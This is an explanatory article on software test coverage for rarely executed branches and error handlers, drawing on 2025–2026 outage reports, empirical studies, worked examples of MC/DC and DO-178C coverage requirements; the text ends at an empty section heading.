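# Coverage criteria and formal analysis for rarely executed program branches

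## Rarely executed branches and why ordinary tests miss their defects

A branch is one of the ways execution can continue after a program tests a condition. Most large programs contain many branches that run only when something goes wrong, such as when a disk fills up, a connection drops, or a configuration file is missing a field. Code that runs only after an operation has failed is an error handler, and the route that execution takes from the failure through that code is an exception path. Everyday use and most tests seldom follow this path, so a defect on it can go unnoticed for years, until an operation fails and the handler has to work. Engineers can direct attention to such code by measuring which parts of a program their tests have run, making operations fail on purpose, computing an input that leads to a chosen line, exploring every state a system can get into, or estimating from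 past runs how much behaviour they have yet to see.

A short piece of real code makes the basic terms easier to follow. It is simplified from code in the programming language Lua that Cloudflare (2025) published after an outage on 5 December 2025. Cloudflare relays and filters web traffic for its customers' sites.

```lua
if rule.action == "execute" then
  rule.execute.results = results[rule.execute.index]
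end
```

Here `rule` holds the outcome of applying one filtering rule to one request. Every rule has an action, such as blocking the request or logging it. The action "execute" means the program should evaluate another set of rules. If the action is "execute", the program takes the branch containing the second line, which copies in the results of that other set. Otherwise it takes the empty branch and continues after `end`.

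The comparison in the first line is a condition, a true-or-false expression that contains no "and" or "or". A decision is a whole true-or-false expression made of one or more conditions, and the decision in this fragment has only one. A more cautious programmer might have written `rule.action == "execute" and rule.execute ~= nil`, which also checks that the object on the next line exists. That decision has two conditions but still only two branches.

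Structural coverage measures how much of a program's structure a set of tests has exercised. Statement coverage counts the statements that have run, and branch coverage counts the branches. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, applies to the most critical avionics software and measures each condition separately. Two tests give the fragment full branch coverage, one with a request that meets an "execute" rule and one with a request that meets a "block" rule. Both tests pass even though the code is faulty.

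### What a test must do to expose a fault

A fault is a defect in the program's text, and a failure is incorrect behaviour visible from outside the program. *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) sets out definitions from the software-testing researchers Ammann and Offutt, who name four conditions for observing a failure. The test must reach the faulty code. Running that code must put the program into an incorrect state, which they call infection. The infection must propagate to the program's final state or output. Finally, the test oracle, which judges whether a test's result is correct, must check the part that is wrong.

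According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), Voas's earlier analysis covered only execution, infection and propagation, and Li and Offutt later added the fourth step, which concerns the oracle. Each step is necessary for detection, which *FLIMs* (2025) formally defines as the conjunction of all four, so a test that fails at any one of them misses the fault.

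In the Cloudflare fragment, three of the steps are easy. Any request that meets an "execute" rule reaches the second line. If the object `rule.execute` is missing, Lua immediately raises an exception, which travels up to the web server and produces an error page that even the crudest oracle will detect. But the object is missing only if an earlier part of the program has skipped the rule. That had never happened in years of service, so requests kept reaching the fault without infecting anything.

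Other faults corrupt the program's final state but still go undetected. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) points out that a test can pass even when most of the final state is wrong, if the oracle examines only the part that is right. Error handlers seem especially prone to this. When a handler writes a line to a log and continues, the program looks healthy, and a test that checks only whether it is still running will miss any lost data.

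### The arithmetic of missing a branch

Suppose that a single random run of a program takes a certain branch with probability *p*. If *n* test runs are independent, the probability that none of them takes it is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a branch runs once in 100,000 times, the probability that 10,000 random tests all miss it is 0.99999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 0.905. Reducing that probability to 5% takes roughly 300,000 tests. A service that handles ten million requests a day runs the same branch about a hundred times daily, so its users are very likely to run it before its testers do.

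That calculation covers only the first of the four steps. The chance that one run exposes the fault is the product of the chances that the run reaches the fault, that reaching it corrupts the state, that the corruption gets to an output, and that the oracle catches it. If one visit in ten corrupts the state, half the corruptions reach an output, and the oracle catches half of those, then one run in four million exposes the fault, and 10,000 tests miss it 99.75% of the time.

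The formula assumes that tests resemble real use, but they often do not. People tend to choose test cases in which the program should work. In an experiment by Teasley and colleagues, developers preferred to test expected behaviour, and greater expertise only partly reduced this preference.

Laboratory tests can miss defects because lab conditions differ from those in production. On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed around the world because of a defect that had begun rolling out in July and had run everywhere for more than three months without trouble. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the company's labs had used a different mix of traffic and equipment and had concentrated on less powerful machines, whereas the defect was worse on those with many processor cores. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames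 Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), the failure was triggered when Teams traffic happened to switch over to the affected gateway servers while their capacity was down by 14%. More than 80% of those servers stopped responding. Another month of the same lab tests would probably have helped very little, since *p* was much smaller in the lab than in production.

In the extreme case, *p* is zero until somebody changes a setting, and then it is close to one. Three large outages in 2025 followed this pattern.

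### Three outages in 2025

The outage of 5 December began with Cloudflare's effort to protect its customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building web pages. Cloudflare was enlarging the buffer in which its firewall holds the body of each request, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the gradual rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger buffer. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They did this through the global configuration system, which had no gradual mode and reached every server within seconds.

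The tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which called a separate set of test rules. To disable it, the engineers applied a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly turning off a misbehaving rule. They followed the written procedure and had used the kill switch in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule. The program correctly skipped the rule, so it never created the object `rule.execute`. The fragment above then ran. Because the action was still "execute", the second line tried to read from the missing object, and Lua raised an exception. Visitors received HTTP status 500, the code for an internal server error.

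The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50, reverted the change at 09:11 and restored all traffic at 09:12. The failure affected only sites that ran on the older of the company's two proxy programs and used its managed ruleset. Those sites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic and were down for about 25 minutes.

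The branches involved had each run before, but never in the same request. "Execute" rules ran in normal service, and the code that skips a disabled rule had run in earlier incidents. Tests could have covered every branch and still missed the fault, because branch coverage does not measure combinations of branches.

Cloudflare wrote that languages with strong type systems prevent this sort of error, and its newer proxy, written in Rust, processed the same change without trouble. The company's larger outage on 18 November 2025 suggests that this protection is limited. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. The query supplied a file of "features", the traits a machine-learning model uses to detect requests from bots. About 60 features were in use, but the duplicates pushed the file past the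 software's limit of 200. The Rust code checked the limit and produced an error value, but then called `unwrap()`, which extracts the value from a result and crashes the program if the result is an error. Rust had required the programmer to account for the possible error, but a deliberate crash met that requirement.

The older proxy read the same file without crashing but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked large numbers of legitimate visitors. A test oracle that checked only for error codes would have passed that version. The first errors appeared shortly after 11:20 UTC, and core traffic was largely flowing again by 14:30.

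Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows how a defect can survive in a branch that nobody has run. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, the failure occurred in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to a Google service is within its owner's quota and policies. On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region, but only a certain kind of policy change could make the code run, and no such change occurred during the rollout. On 12 June somebody inserted one with some fields left blank by mistake, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code followed a null pointer, a reference to nothing, and because it had no error handler, Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

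Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the new code within 40. In the largest regions, recovery exposed a second gap in rarely used code. All the restarting copies of Service Control accessed the same database at once and overloaded it, because the program lacked the usual precaution of waiting a random, increasing interval before each retry. The region us-central-1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* puts the whole disruption, including products that recovered more slowly, at about seven hours, and lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the companies affected.

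In all three cases the trigger was data or configuration that spread in seconds, while code changes went through gradual rollouts. A gradual rollout is a test with inputs from real users, so the formula applies to it too. If the triggering data do not exist during the rollout, *p* is zero, and adding regions or days does not help.

Cloudflare drew much the same conclusion. In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan dated 19 December, it promised to release configuration with the same staged checks as software and to test how each system behaves when its inputs are bad. It announced in *Code Orange* (2026), on 1 May 2026, that the work was complete. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes in stages and withdraws them automatically if the network's health declines. A program that cannot read a new configuration file keeps the old one. If it has no old one, it lets traffic through or stops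 it, depending on what engineers decided in advance. The company also wrote down its coding rules, one of which bans `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, and AI code reviewers now check every change against them. Cloudflare traces both outages to a habit of writing code as though its inputs would always be valid.

Changing that habit took longer than changing the deployment system. On 20 February 2026, in the middle of the programme, a cleanup task written as part of it queried Cloudflare's address database for the blocks of internet addresses awaiting deletion. The request included the right flag but gave it no value. According to Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, the server treated the empty value as a request for all the blocks, and the task began deleting them. About 1,100 blocks belonging to customers became unreachable, and full repair took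 just over six hours. The engineers had tested the steps that a customer would follow, but not a task that made changes by itself.

### How often test suites exercise exceptions

Outages are a biased sample, since companies do not publish post-mortems about handlers that worked. Hora and Fraser (2026) studied more ordinary practice in *Exceptional Behaviors*. They ran the test suites of 25 Python systems and recorded every exception, which is a signal that an operation could not proceed normally, including exceptions that the program caught internally before they reached a test. Ten of the systems were popular packages such as Flask and Requests, and fifteen were libraries from Python's standard distribution. The tests made 17.9 million calls to 5,372 methods, which are named units of code.

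Of those methods 21.4% raised an exception at least once. Within that group the median method did so in 1 call out of 10, and in a quarter of the group the figure was 1 in 100 or lower. The median number of calls that raised an exception was four. Behind these medians lies a very wide spread:

| Share of calls that raise an exception | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 576 (50.0%) | a message-definition method in Pylint, 1 call in 1,279,848 |
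| More than 10%, up to 50% | 327 (28.4%) | `is_ipv4_address` in Requests, 15 calls in 52 |
| More than 50%, under 90% | 111 (9.6%) | `with_suffix` in pathlib, 63 calls in 91 |
| 90% or more | 136 (11.8%) | `get_module_and_frameid` in Pylint, all 3,618 calls |

Hora and Fraser caution that an exception does not always mean that something abnormal has happened. The last row shows why, since the Pylint method uses an exception to end a loop. Python programmers often try an operation and catch the exception where others would check first, so a test suite can raise thousands of exceptions without testing a real failure. Counting exceptions to measure how well suites test failures will therefore badly overrate some of them.

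The `is_ipv4_address` example shows a different weakness. The method reports whether a piece of text is a valid internet address, and 15 of its 52 calls raised an exception. Only 2 came from the test that checks invalid addresses. The other 13 were by-products of tests for something else, so no oracle checked the exception path in those calls.

Some of the 78.6% of methods that raised nothing cannot fail, while others can fail but never did so under test. The second group matters most for rare branches, but a runtime record cannot distinguish it from the first, so the study probably understates how much exceptional behaviour goes untested. The choice of systems also suggests an underestimate, because Hora and Fraser picked widely used projects, whose tests are presumably better than average. They do not extend their findings to other systems or languages.

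### What mishandled errors did to five distributed systems

The classic evidence that error handlers matter out of proportion to their use comes from a 2014 paper by Yuan, Luo and colleagues. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems for storing or processing data: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. It classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of those 48, the program had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other 150.

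In all but one case, the programmers had written a check for the error but handled it incorrectly. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the mistake was trivial. Most often the handler did nothing or only wrote to a log. Sometimes it caught a far broader class of errors than the programmer intended and shut down the whole cluster. In one case, the handler contained only a "TODO" comment and a logging statement, and the unhandled error brought down a MapReduce cluster of 4,000 machines.

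The sampling method limits what the percentages mean. Yuan and colleagues took tickets from the projects' public bug trackers, kept those dated 2010 or later and marked as severe, dropped those in which the same person had reported and fixed the problem, and drew about 40 at random for each system. The pooled figures therefore weight the systems almost equally, although HBase had 5,804 reported failures and Redis 1,192. HBase alone supplied 21 of the 48 catastrophic cases. With only 48 cases, a standard 95% interval around the 92% runs from about 80% to 97%. The researchers also acknowledge that bug trackers hold no record of the errors that handlers dealt with correctly, so the study cannot show how often handlers fail, only that a handler had nearly always failed before one of these systems collapsed completely.

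Yuan and colleagues say they could find many of the faults they label "incorrect error handling" by reading the handler blocks alone, and that there were not very many blocks to read (HDFS had 2,652). This is their reply to the objection one might raise that almost any code in a distributed system is reachable from some error handler, so the label would fit nearly every bug.

They then automated the reading with Aspirator, a checker that scans compiled Java programs without running them. It flags handlers that are empty or only write to a log, that abort after catching too broad a class of errors, or that contain "TODO" or "FIXME". Aspirator needs no test to reach a handler, so it doesn't matter how rarely the branch runs. On nine systems with 36,745 handler blocks, it produced 615 warnings, which the researchers sorted into 121 bugs, 379 bad practices and 115 false alarms. They reported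 171 cases to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. Most of these projects already used a respected checker with more than 400 rules.

Some developers welcomed the reports, but one replied that he could see no reason to handle every exception. In HBase, a programmer had left a handler empty and commented that the exception would never occur. An integer overflow could trigger it, and ignoring it could have lost data. Aspirator also found five empty handlers in its source code. Cloudflare's later ban on `unwrap()` is the same type of check. It takes little effort to apply, ignores context, and would have caught the November fault. Neither rule applies to the December fragment, which contains no handler.

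A further 23% of the catastrophic failures involved system-specific mistakes that a test would have exposed by running every statement in the handler. In the remaining 34%, the handler was reasonable for the case its author had in mind. In one of these failures, a client machine with faulty memory read a block of data from HDFS, computed the wrong checksum and reported the block as corrupt. It did the same for the second and third copies, and for almost every other block it read. The handler on the central server accepted each report without checking the copies and marked the blocks as beyond recovery, which made intact data unavailable to every user. A test with only one damaged copy would have run the same handler and passed.

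## How modified condition/decision coverage works and what DO-178C requires

Running an error handler once is a weak test, because one run can miss errors in the decisions that lead to the handler and in those inside it. Structural coverage criteria can be roughly ordered by how much of the logic in a program's decisions they require tests to exercise.

Statement coverage is the least demanding criterion. In the Cloudflare fragment, one request that meets an "execute" rule runs every statement, so a suite can reach full statement coverage without taking the empty branch. Decision coverage requires tests that make each decision true at least once and false at least once. For an `if` statement this amounts to branch coverage, but decisions also occur elsewhere. The line `safe = a or b` contains one, although the program may not act on `safe` until much later. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision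 Coverage of Rust* (Zaeske, Albini and colleagues, 2024) recounts that some engineers wanted to count only the decisions at branch points. A team of aviation regulators rejected that reading in 2002 because it would weaken the stricter criteria by excluding logic that a programmer had moved out of the `if`.

NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) compares the higher steps on the decision "A or B". In the table below, 10 means a test where A is true and B is false.

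| Criterion | What the tests must do | Tests that suffice | Wrong code that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | Make the decision true once and false once | 10, 00 | A |
| Condition coverage | Make each condition true once and false once | 10, 01 | code that is always true |
| Condition/decision coverage | Meet both of the demands above | 11, 00 | A; B; A and B |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can by itself change the outcome | 10, 01, 00 | A or B, but not both |
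| Multiple-condition coverage | Try every combination | 11, 10, 01, 00 | none |

Condition coverage does not fit well into the hierarchy of coverage criteria, because a test suite can satisfy it and still fail decision coverage. The two tests that satisfy it here never make this decision false.

Multiple-condition coverage catches every mistake in how a decision combines its conditions, but a decision with *n* independent conditions needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> tests. In an exercise from Hayhurst and colleagues, a decision has 36 conditions and tests run at 100 per second, so running them all would take nearly 22 years. MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests for the same decision. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) presented MC/DC as a way to keep many of the benefits of exhaustive testing while the number of tests grows only linearly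 with the number of conditions.

Large decisions exist in airborne software but are very unusual. In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, Chilenski (2001) collected 20,256 Boolean expressions from the software of five airborne systems. The longest had 76 conditions, but only 1.5% had more than five. About 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage.

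### The full definition and a worked example

MC/DC has four parts:

1. The tests use every point of entry to the program and every exit from it.
2. They make every decision both true and false.
3. They make every condition both true and false.
4. They show that each condition independently affects its decision's outcome.

A test pair that satisfies the fourth part changes both the condition and the decision, so it also satisfies the second and third parts. Engineers call such a pair an independence pair.

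Suppose that a program shuts a valve if an operator has pressed "stop" (A), or if the pressure reading is high (B) and the sensor is healthy (C). The decision is "A or (B and C)", and its three conditions have eight combinations. Chilenski lists four that are enough:

| A B C | Outcome | Independence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | false | with 101 for A; with 011 for B |
| 010 | false | with 011 for C |
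| 011 | true | with 001 for B; with 010 for C |
| 101 | true | with 001 for A |

Tests 001 and 101 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A must have caused the change. Tests 001 and 011 show the same for B, and tests 010 and 011 show it for C.

Two tests, 000 and 100, would satisfy decision coverage. They differ only in whether the operator presses the button, and the pressure never rises in either. MC/DC also requires a test with a high reading from a faulty sensor (010), the sort of case that ordinary testing skips. If the programmer had forgotten to check the sensor, that test would shut the valve and expose the mistake. If the programmer had written "or" in place of "and", test 001 would come out true instead of false.

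These four tests leave the other four combinations of conditions untried. Of the 256 possible truth tables for three conditions, 16 give the correct result on all four tests, so 15 wrong tables would pass. With one of them, the valve stays open when the operator presses "stop" while a healthy sensor reports high pressure.

For the more cautious version of the Cloudflare fragment, `rule.action == "execute" and rule.execute ~= nil`, MC/DC requires tests showing that the second condition can change the outcome. One of them must supply a rule whose action is "execute" and whose `execute` object is missing, the combination that caused the outage of 5 December. But the code in service had only the first condition, and two ordinary requests gave it full MC/DC. The criterion requires tests only for conditions in the code, so it did not require one for the missing nil check.

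MC/DC also tests numeric comparisons weakly. The expression `altitude > 2500` is one condition, so a test at 25 and another at 32,000 satisfy MC/DC. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed 5,200 by mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501, which check both the threshold and the comparison operator. Chilenski proposes adding a similar rule to the definition. About 32% of the conditions in his sample were comparisons of this general kind.

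### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

In the worked example, each pair of tests changes one condition and holds the others fixed. This is unique-cause MC/DC, the form that the aviation standard DO-178B described in 1992. A looser form, masking MC/DC, lets other conditions change between the two tests as long as those changes are masked, meaning that they cannot affect the outcome. A true value on one side of an "or" masks the other side, as does a false value on one side of an "and".

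In "A or (B and C)", condition A affects the outcome only when "B and C" is false, which is true for three of the four combinations of B and C. The unique-cause form requires B and C to keep the same values in both tests, so there are three possible test pairs for A. The masking form lets B and C change between tests as long as "B and C" is false in both, so there are nine.

The looser form also handles decisions that the unique-cause form cannot. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", DO-178B counts the two appearances of A as separate conditions, but neither can change without the other. Chilenski found conditions coupled this tightly in only 72 of his 20,256 expressions, so the problem has rarely arisen in aircraft software.

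The two forms have different minimum numbers of tests. For *N* conditions that each appear once, the unique-cause form needs at least *N* + 1. This can be shown by drawing each test as a dot and, for each condition, joining its pair of tests with a line. The lines can't form a loop, because following the loop back to its starting test would change some condition once and never change it back. A drawing with *N* lines and no loops has at least *N* + 1 dots.

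Under the masking form, loops are possible. Each pair still consists of one test with a true outcome and one with a false outcome. With *t* true tests and *f* false tests there are at most *t* × *f* pairs, and each pair can serve only one condition, so *t* × *f* must be at least *N*. The total *t* + *f* is smallest when the two numbers are about equal, which gives a minimum of

2√*N*, rounded up.

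For the 76-condition expression the minimum is 18 tests instead of 77.

The decision "(a or b) and (c or d)" is the smallest example of the saving. Its four conditions need five tests under the unique-cause form, for example 0001, 0100, 0101, 0110 and 1001. Under the masking form four are enough, namely 1010, 0101, 0010 and 1000:

| Condition | True outcome | False outcome | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
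| a | 1010 | 0010 | nothing |
| b | 0101 | 0010 | c and d swap values, but "c or d" stays true |
| c | 1010 | 1000 | nothing |
| d | 0101 | 1000 | a and b swap values, but "a or b" stays true |

The missing fifth test can matter. If the programmer had written "(a and c) or (b and d)", the code would give the right answer on all four masking tests but the wrong answer on 0110, which is in the unique-cause set.

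Chilenski nevertheless recommends the masking form, having found almost no difference between the two forms in the errors they are likely to detect. A team of certification authorities agreed in February 2001 that masking should be acceptable, and DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B about a decade later, allows either form. Masking usually saves far fewer tests than the square root suggests. The two forms are identical when a decision uses only "and" or only "or", and Hayhurst and colleagues write that they generally take the same number of tests. In practice, masking helps because more pairs qualify, so tests that engineers wrote for other reasons are more likely to count.

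A minimal test suite is also fragile. *EQ-Robin* (Lee and Nam, 2025) describes a decision with five conditions and a six-test suite in which only one test makes the first condition false. If the real system cannot produce that combination, or if producing it would be dangerous, no pair of tests remains to show that condition's effect, and the suite no longer reaches 100% coverage. The paper's program rearranges the expression into equivalent forms, generates a minimal suite from each, and stops at the first suite in which every test is possible. This problem probably affects rare branches more than most code, since the combinations that lead to them often involve broken equipment.

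Masking also makes MC/DC depend on how a programmer structures the code. Hayhurst and colleagues compare the single statement `E := (B or C) and D` with an equivalent pair, `A := B or C` followed by `E := A and D`. The tests 101, 010 and 001, which give the values of B, C and D in that order, achieve full MC/DC for each of the two short statements but not for the single long one. C is true in only one test, and D is false in that test, so the effect of C never reaches E. Splitting the statement therefore lets an inadequate suite pass without changing what the program does. The suite meets the criterion for C even though C's effect does not propagate, and propagation is one of the four steps to a visible failure.

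### How a compiler measures MC/DC

For years engineers did this analysis by hand or bought specialised tools, but ordinary compilers now do it. The commercial Green Hills compiler gained MC/DC support in 2019, Clang in 2023, and GCC (the GNU Compiler Collection) in 2024 with version 14. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) describes how GCC inserts a few extra instructions at each condition to record, as the program runs, which outcomes had an independent effect.

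The difficulty is that evaluating a condition does not prove that it mattered. Kvalsvik's example is the decision

((x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and x5)

The program evaluates it from left to right and stops as soon as the result is certain. While compiling, GCC works out a masking table, which lists the earlier conditions that lose their influence when a later one has a particular outcome:

| Outcome | Conditions it masks |
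|---|---|
| x2 is true | x1 |
| x4 is true | x3 |
| x4 is false | x1, x2 |
| x5 is false | x1, x2, x3, x4 |

On the input 01001, in which only x2 and x5 are true, the program first records x1 as false. It then finds x2 true, which makes "x1 or x2" true whatever x1 is, so it erases the record for x1 and records x2 as true. Next it records x3 as false. When x4 also turns out false, the whole decision is false regardless of x1 and x2, so the program erases the record for x2, records x4 as false, and never evaluates x5. The run counts as covering two outcomes, "x3 is false" and "x4 is false", whereas plain condition coverage would have counted four.

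Coverage is complete once GCC has credited all ten outcomes, a true and a false one for each condition. GCC does not store pairs of tests. The masking form doesn't require it to for a decision like this one, because any run in which x3 being true affected the result can be paired with any run in which x3 being false did. GCC records the outcomes in two rows of bits, one for true and one for false. GCC 14 limits each row to 32 or 64 bits, depending on the machine, so a decision can have at most 32 or 64 conditions.

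GCC analyses control flow after translating the source, so the same method works for C, C++, D and, experimentally, Rust. It does not work for Go, whose translator arranges decisions differently. Clang analyses the source text. The first version of its MC/DC support handled C and C++ decisions with up to six conditions, and its developers relaxed that limit in 2024.

The terms "decision" and "condition" also need defining for Rust, because many of its decisions contain no "and" or "or". One example is pattern matching, in which a program checks whether data have a certain shape. The pattern `[Some(first), None, Some(1..)]` matches only a list of three items in which the first is present, the second is absent, and the third is present and at least 1. Zaeske and colleagues propose treating every pattern that can fail to match as a decision, and each part of it that can fail by itself as a condition.

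The proposal by Zaeske and colleagues would make coverage include many exception paths. In Rust, a question mark after an operation means "continue with the result, or leave this function and return the error". They treat the question mark as a hidden decision, so full coverage would require a test in which the operation fails. It is unclear whether the same would apply to the `unwrap()` call behind Cloudflare's November outage, because its check for an error is inside a library function and not in the caller's code.

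Measuring coverage in Rust also requires a tool that includes much of a compiler. The usual technique of expanding the source and adding counters to it does not work on Rust's macros, which generate code during compilation. In September 2024 the Rust project was building MC/DC measurement into its own compiler.

### Measuring the Linux kernel

The largest public attempt to apply the criterion is on the Linux kernel. Boeing is working to use Linux in several safety-critical avionics applications, according to *Measuring Code Coverage of the Linux Kernel in Accordance with RTCA DO-178C* (2024), from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety-critical systems. Boeing and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign chose llvm-cov, Clang's coverage tool.

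*Making Linux Fly* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two obstacles to measuring MC/DC in the Linux kernel. Compilers had only just gained MC/DC support, and the kernel had no suitable way to keep the coverage data. Zhang and colleagues solved the second problem by reusing part of an old set of changes meant for performance tuning, and they call the result the first infrastructure for measuring the kernel's MC/DC. An engineer compiles the kernel with Clang 18 or later to add coverage counters, starts it on a simulated computer, runs three existing collections of kernel tests, and extracts the data for a report.

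The Illinois group first sent its changes to the kernel's developers in August 2024 as *Enable measuring the kernel's Source-based Code Coverage and MC/DC with Clang* (2024). Levin (2025) updated them for a newer kernel in *Enable Clang's Source-based Code Coverage and MC/DC for x86-64* and posted them again in October 2025, still as a request for comments. The instrumented kernel booted on a virtual machine. In March 2026, Levin posted *gcov*, a separate set of four changes that provides the same measurement for kernels compiled with GCC.

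Both proposals include results for individual lines. In a sample from the GCC version, one line checks that a record exists and that its file name matches a given name. The line ran 4,577,658 times, but the tool counted only two of its four condition outcomes as covered. Neither condition was covered as true. Both would have been if the whole "and" expression had ever been true, so the branch it guards had never run. A report of executed lines would have shown that check as one of the best-tested in the file.

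The *llvm-cov* part of the Clang proposal, which adds MC/DC, contains a similar case. A decision scored 50% because only one of its two conditions had an independent effect. The same document gives 46 conditions as the working limit for a kernel decision. Clang accepts up to 32,767, but the record of combinations takes more memory as decisions grow. Interest has also spread to other basic software. *Add developer guide for source-level code coverage* (Gonga, 2026) proposed instructions for measuring MC/DC in LLVM's C library.

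### What DO-178C requires at each level

DO-178C is the document by which aviation authorities judge airborne software. The standards body RTCA publishes it, and a European counterpart has the same content. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft system first assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the worst that could happen if it misbehaved. The level then determines how much testing its developers must show:

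| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements that tests must cover | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | high-level and low-level | statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | hazardous | high-level and low-level | statement and decision |
| C | major | high-level and low-level | statement |
| D | minor | high-level | none |
| E | none | none | none |

High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough to write code from. At levels A and B, someone other than the code's developer must check the structural coverage. The DO-333 supplement describes how developers may use mathematical proof in place of some tests.

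At level A, developers must also verify any machine code that they cannot trace back to the source, although they do not have to achieve MC/DC on it. Compilers sometimes add such code, for example an automatic check that a list index is within range, which creates an error branch that does not appear in the source. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that a test suite with 100% statement coverage of the source may cover 75% or less of the machine code.

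### Why the tests must come from requirements

DO-178C does not allow developers to reach these figures by reading the code and writing whatever tests would run it. They derive their tests from the requirements, and the tests must include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. They confirm that every requirement has tests, and only then do they measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. The code that remains can have four explanations:

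- The tests are incomplete. A requirement covers this code, and engineers write the missing test from that requirement.
- The requirements are incomplete. The code does something necessary that nobody wrote down, so engineers add the requirement and test it.
- The code is dead. It is there by mistake, no requirement calls for it, and the finished system can never run or use it. Developers remove it.
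- The code is deactivated. Developers left it in on purpose, but this configuration does not use it, as with an option for another model of aircraft. They must show that it cannot run by accident, or test it in the configuration that does use it.

DO-178C does not class an error handler as dead code, even if the failure it handles should never happen. A developer therefore cannot delete this kind of defensive code just to improve the coverage figure.

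Hayhurst and colleagues quote official guidance on why tests written from the code are not acceptable. Such tests cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement, and people tend to assume that whatever the code does is correct. The second weakness is severe for error handlers. If a handler catches a failed write, logs the failure and continues, an engineer working from the code will make the write fail, confirm that the log entry appears, and mark the handler as covered. An engineer working from the requirements must first find out what should happen to the data. If no requirement specifies this, the coverage gap has revealed that nobody decided what should happen to the data when a write fails.

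The official guidance also requires a test to compare the code's behaviour with the requirement before the code counts as exercised. The 13 accidental exceptions in `is_ipv4_address` would not count towards coverage under this rule.

In an example from the tutorial, coverage analysis leads to a fault that every test had missed. The requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer mistakenly typed "B and (B xor C)". Four tests written from the requirement all pass. They would give full MC/DC on the correct code, but they do not on the faulty code, because the first part of the expression masks the "xor" whenever B is false. An engineer then uses the requirement to write another test, in which A and C are true and B is false, and the program gives the wrong answer.

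Chilenski regards structural coverage mainly as a check on the development process, and only secondarily as a way to find errors in the product. When coverage was missing, the cause he had noticed most often was an undocumented design or coding decision. In one of his examples, a project's coverage is low because its engineers tested error conditions only superficially. In his view, they should improve how they think about errors, because tests written for the uncovered lines would show only what the system does, not what it should do.

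He demonstrates the need for both kinds of coverage with a classic exercise, a program that reports what type of triangle three lengths form. Some versions check that the lengths form a triangle before working out its type. Another works out the type first and has a separate validity check for each type. Tests based on the requirements suit the first design but may miss several of the checks in the second, although both meet the same requirements. The missed checks handle invalid input, so they are the kind of rare branch that whoever wrote the requirements may never have imagined.

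The same rule applies to the Linux results. Kernel developers wrote the three test collections for their own purposes, not from aviation requirements, so even a perfect MC/DC score would not satisfy DO-178C until somebody had written the requirements and traced each test to one of them.

Even statement coverage, which level C requires, would have helped with Google's Service Control failure of June 2025. A coverage report from the rollout would have listed the faulty quota check as unexecuted. To test it, somebody would then have needed a policy that triggered the check and a requirement for what to do when the policy had blank fields. Cloudflare's code would have passed MC/DC despite its December fault, so any protection had to come from the requirements, for instance one stating that the kill switch must work for rules with every kind of action.

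### What MC/DC costs

Chilenski uses the number of tests as the nearest available measure of cost, and by that measure MC/DC adds less than its reputation suggests. If engineers tested each of his 20,256 expressions separately, decision coverage would take 40,512 combinations of conditions. The unique-cause minimum, calculated from the expression sizes he reports, is about 48,400, or roughly 20% more. The increase is small because four-fifths of the expressions have only one condition. It is concentrated in the longer decisions, so a project with many of them would see a much larger increase.

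These counts leave out most of the labour. For each combination, an engineer has to find a requirement that calls for it, bring the system into that state, work out the expected result and explain any remaining gap. The masking form reduces some of this work because more of the existing tests qualify. Chilenski did not settle whether the errors these tests find justify the expense, which depends on how well coverage predicts whether tests will find faults.

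Coverage tools reduce the labour, but DO-178C requires evidence that they work, because if a tool wrongly reports that a condition has been tested, nobody will look at that condition again. For software at levels A and B, a coverage tool must meet the fourth most demanding of five qualification levels. Zaeske and colleagues expect that large parts of the Rust compiler would have to meet that level, because the measurement relies on them. They consider this a lot of work but feasible.

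## How well coverage predicts that faults will be found

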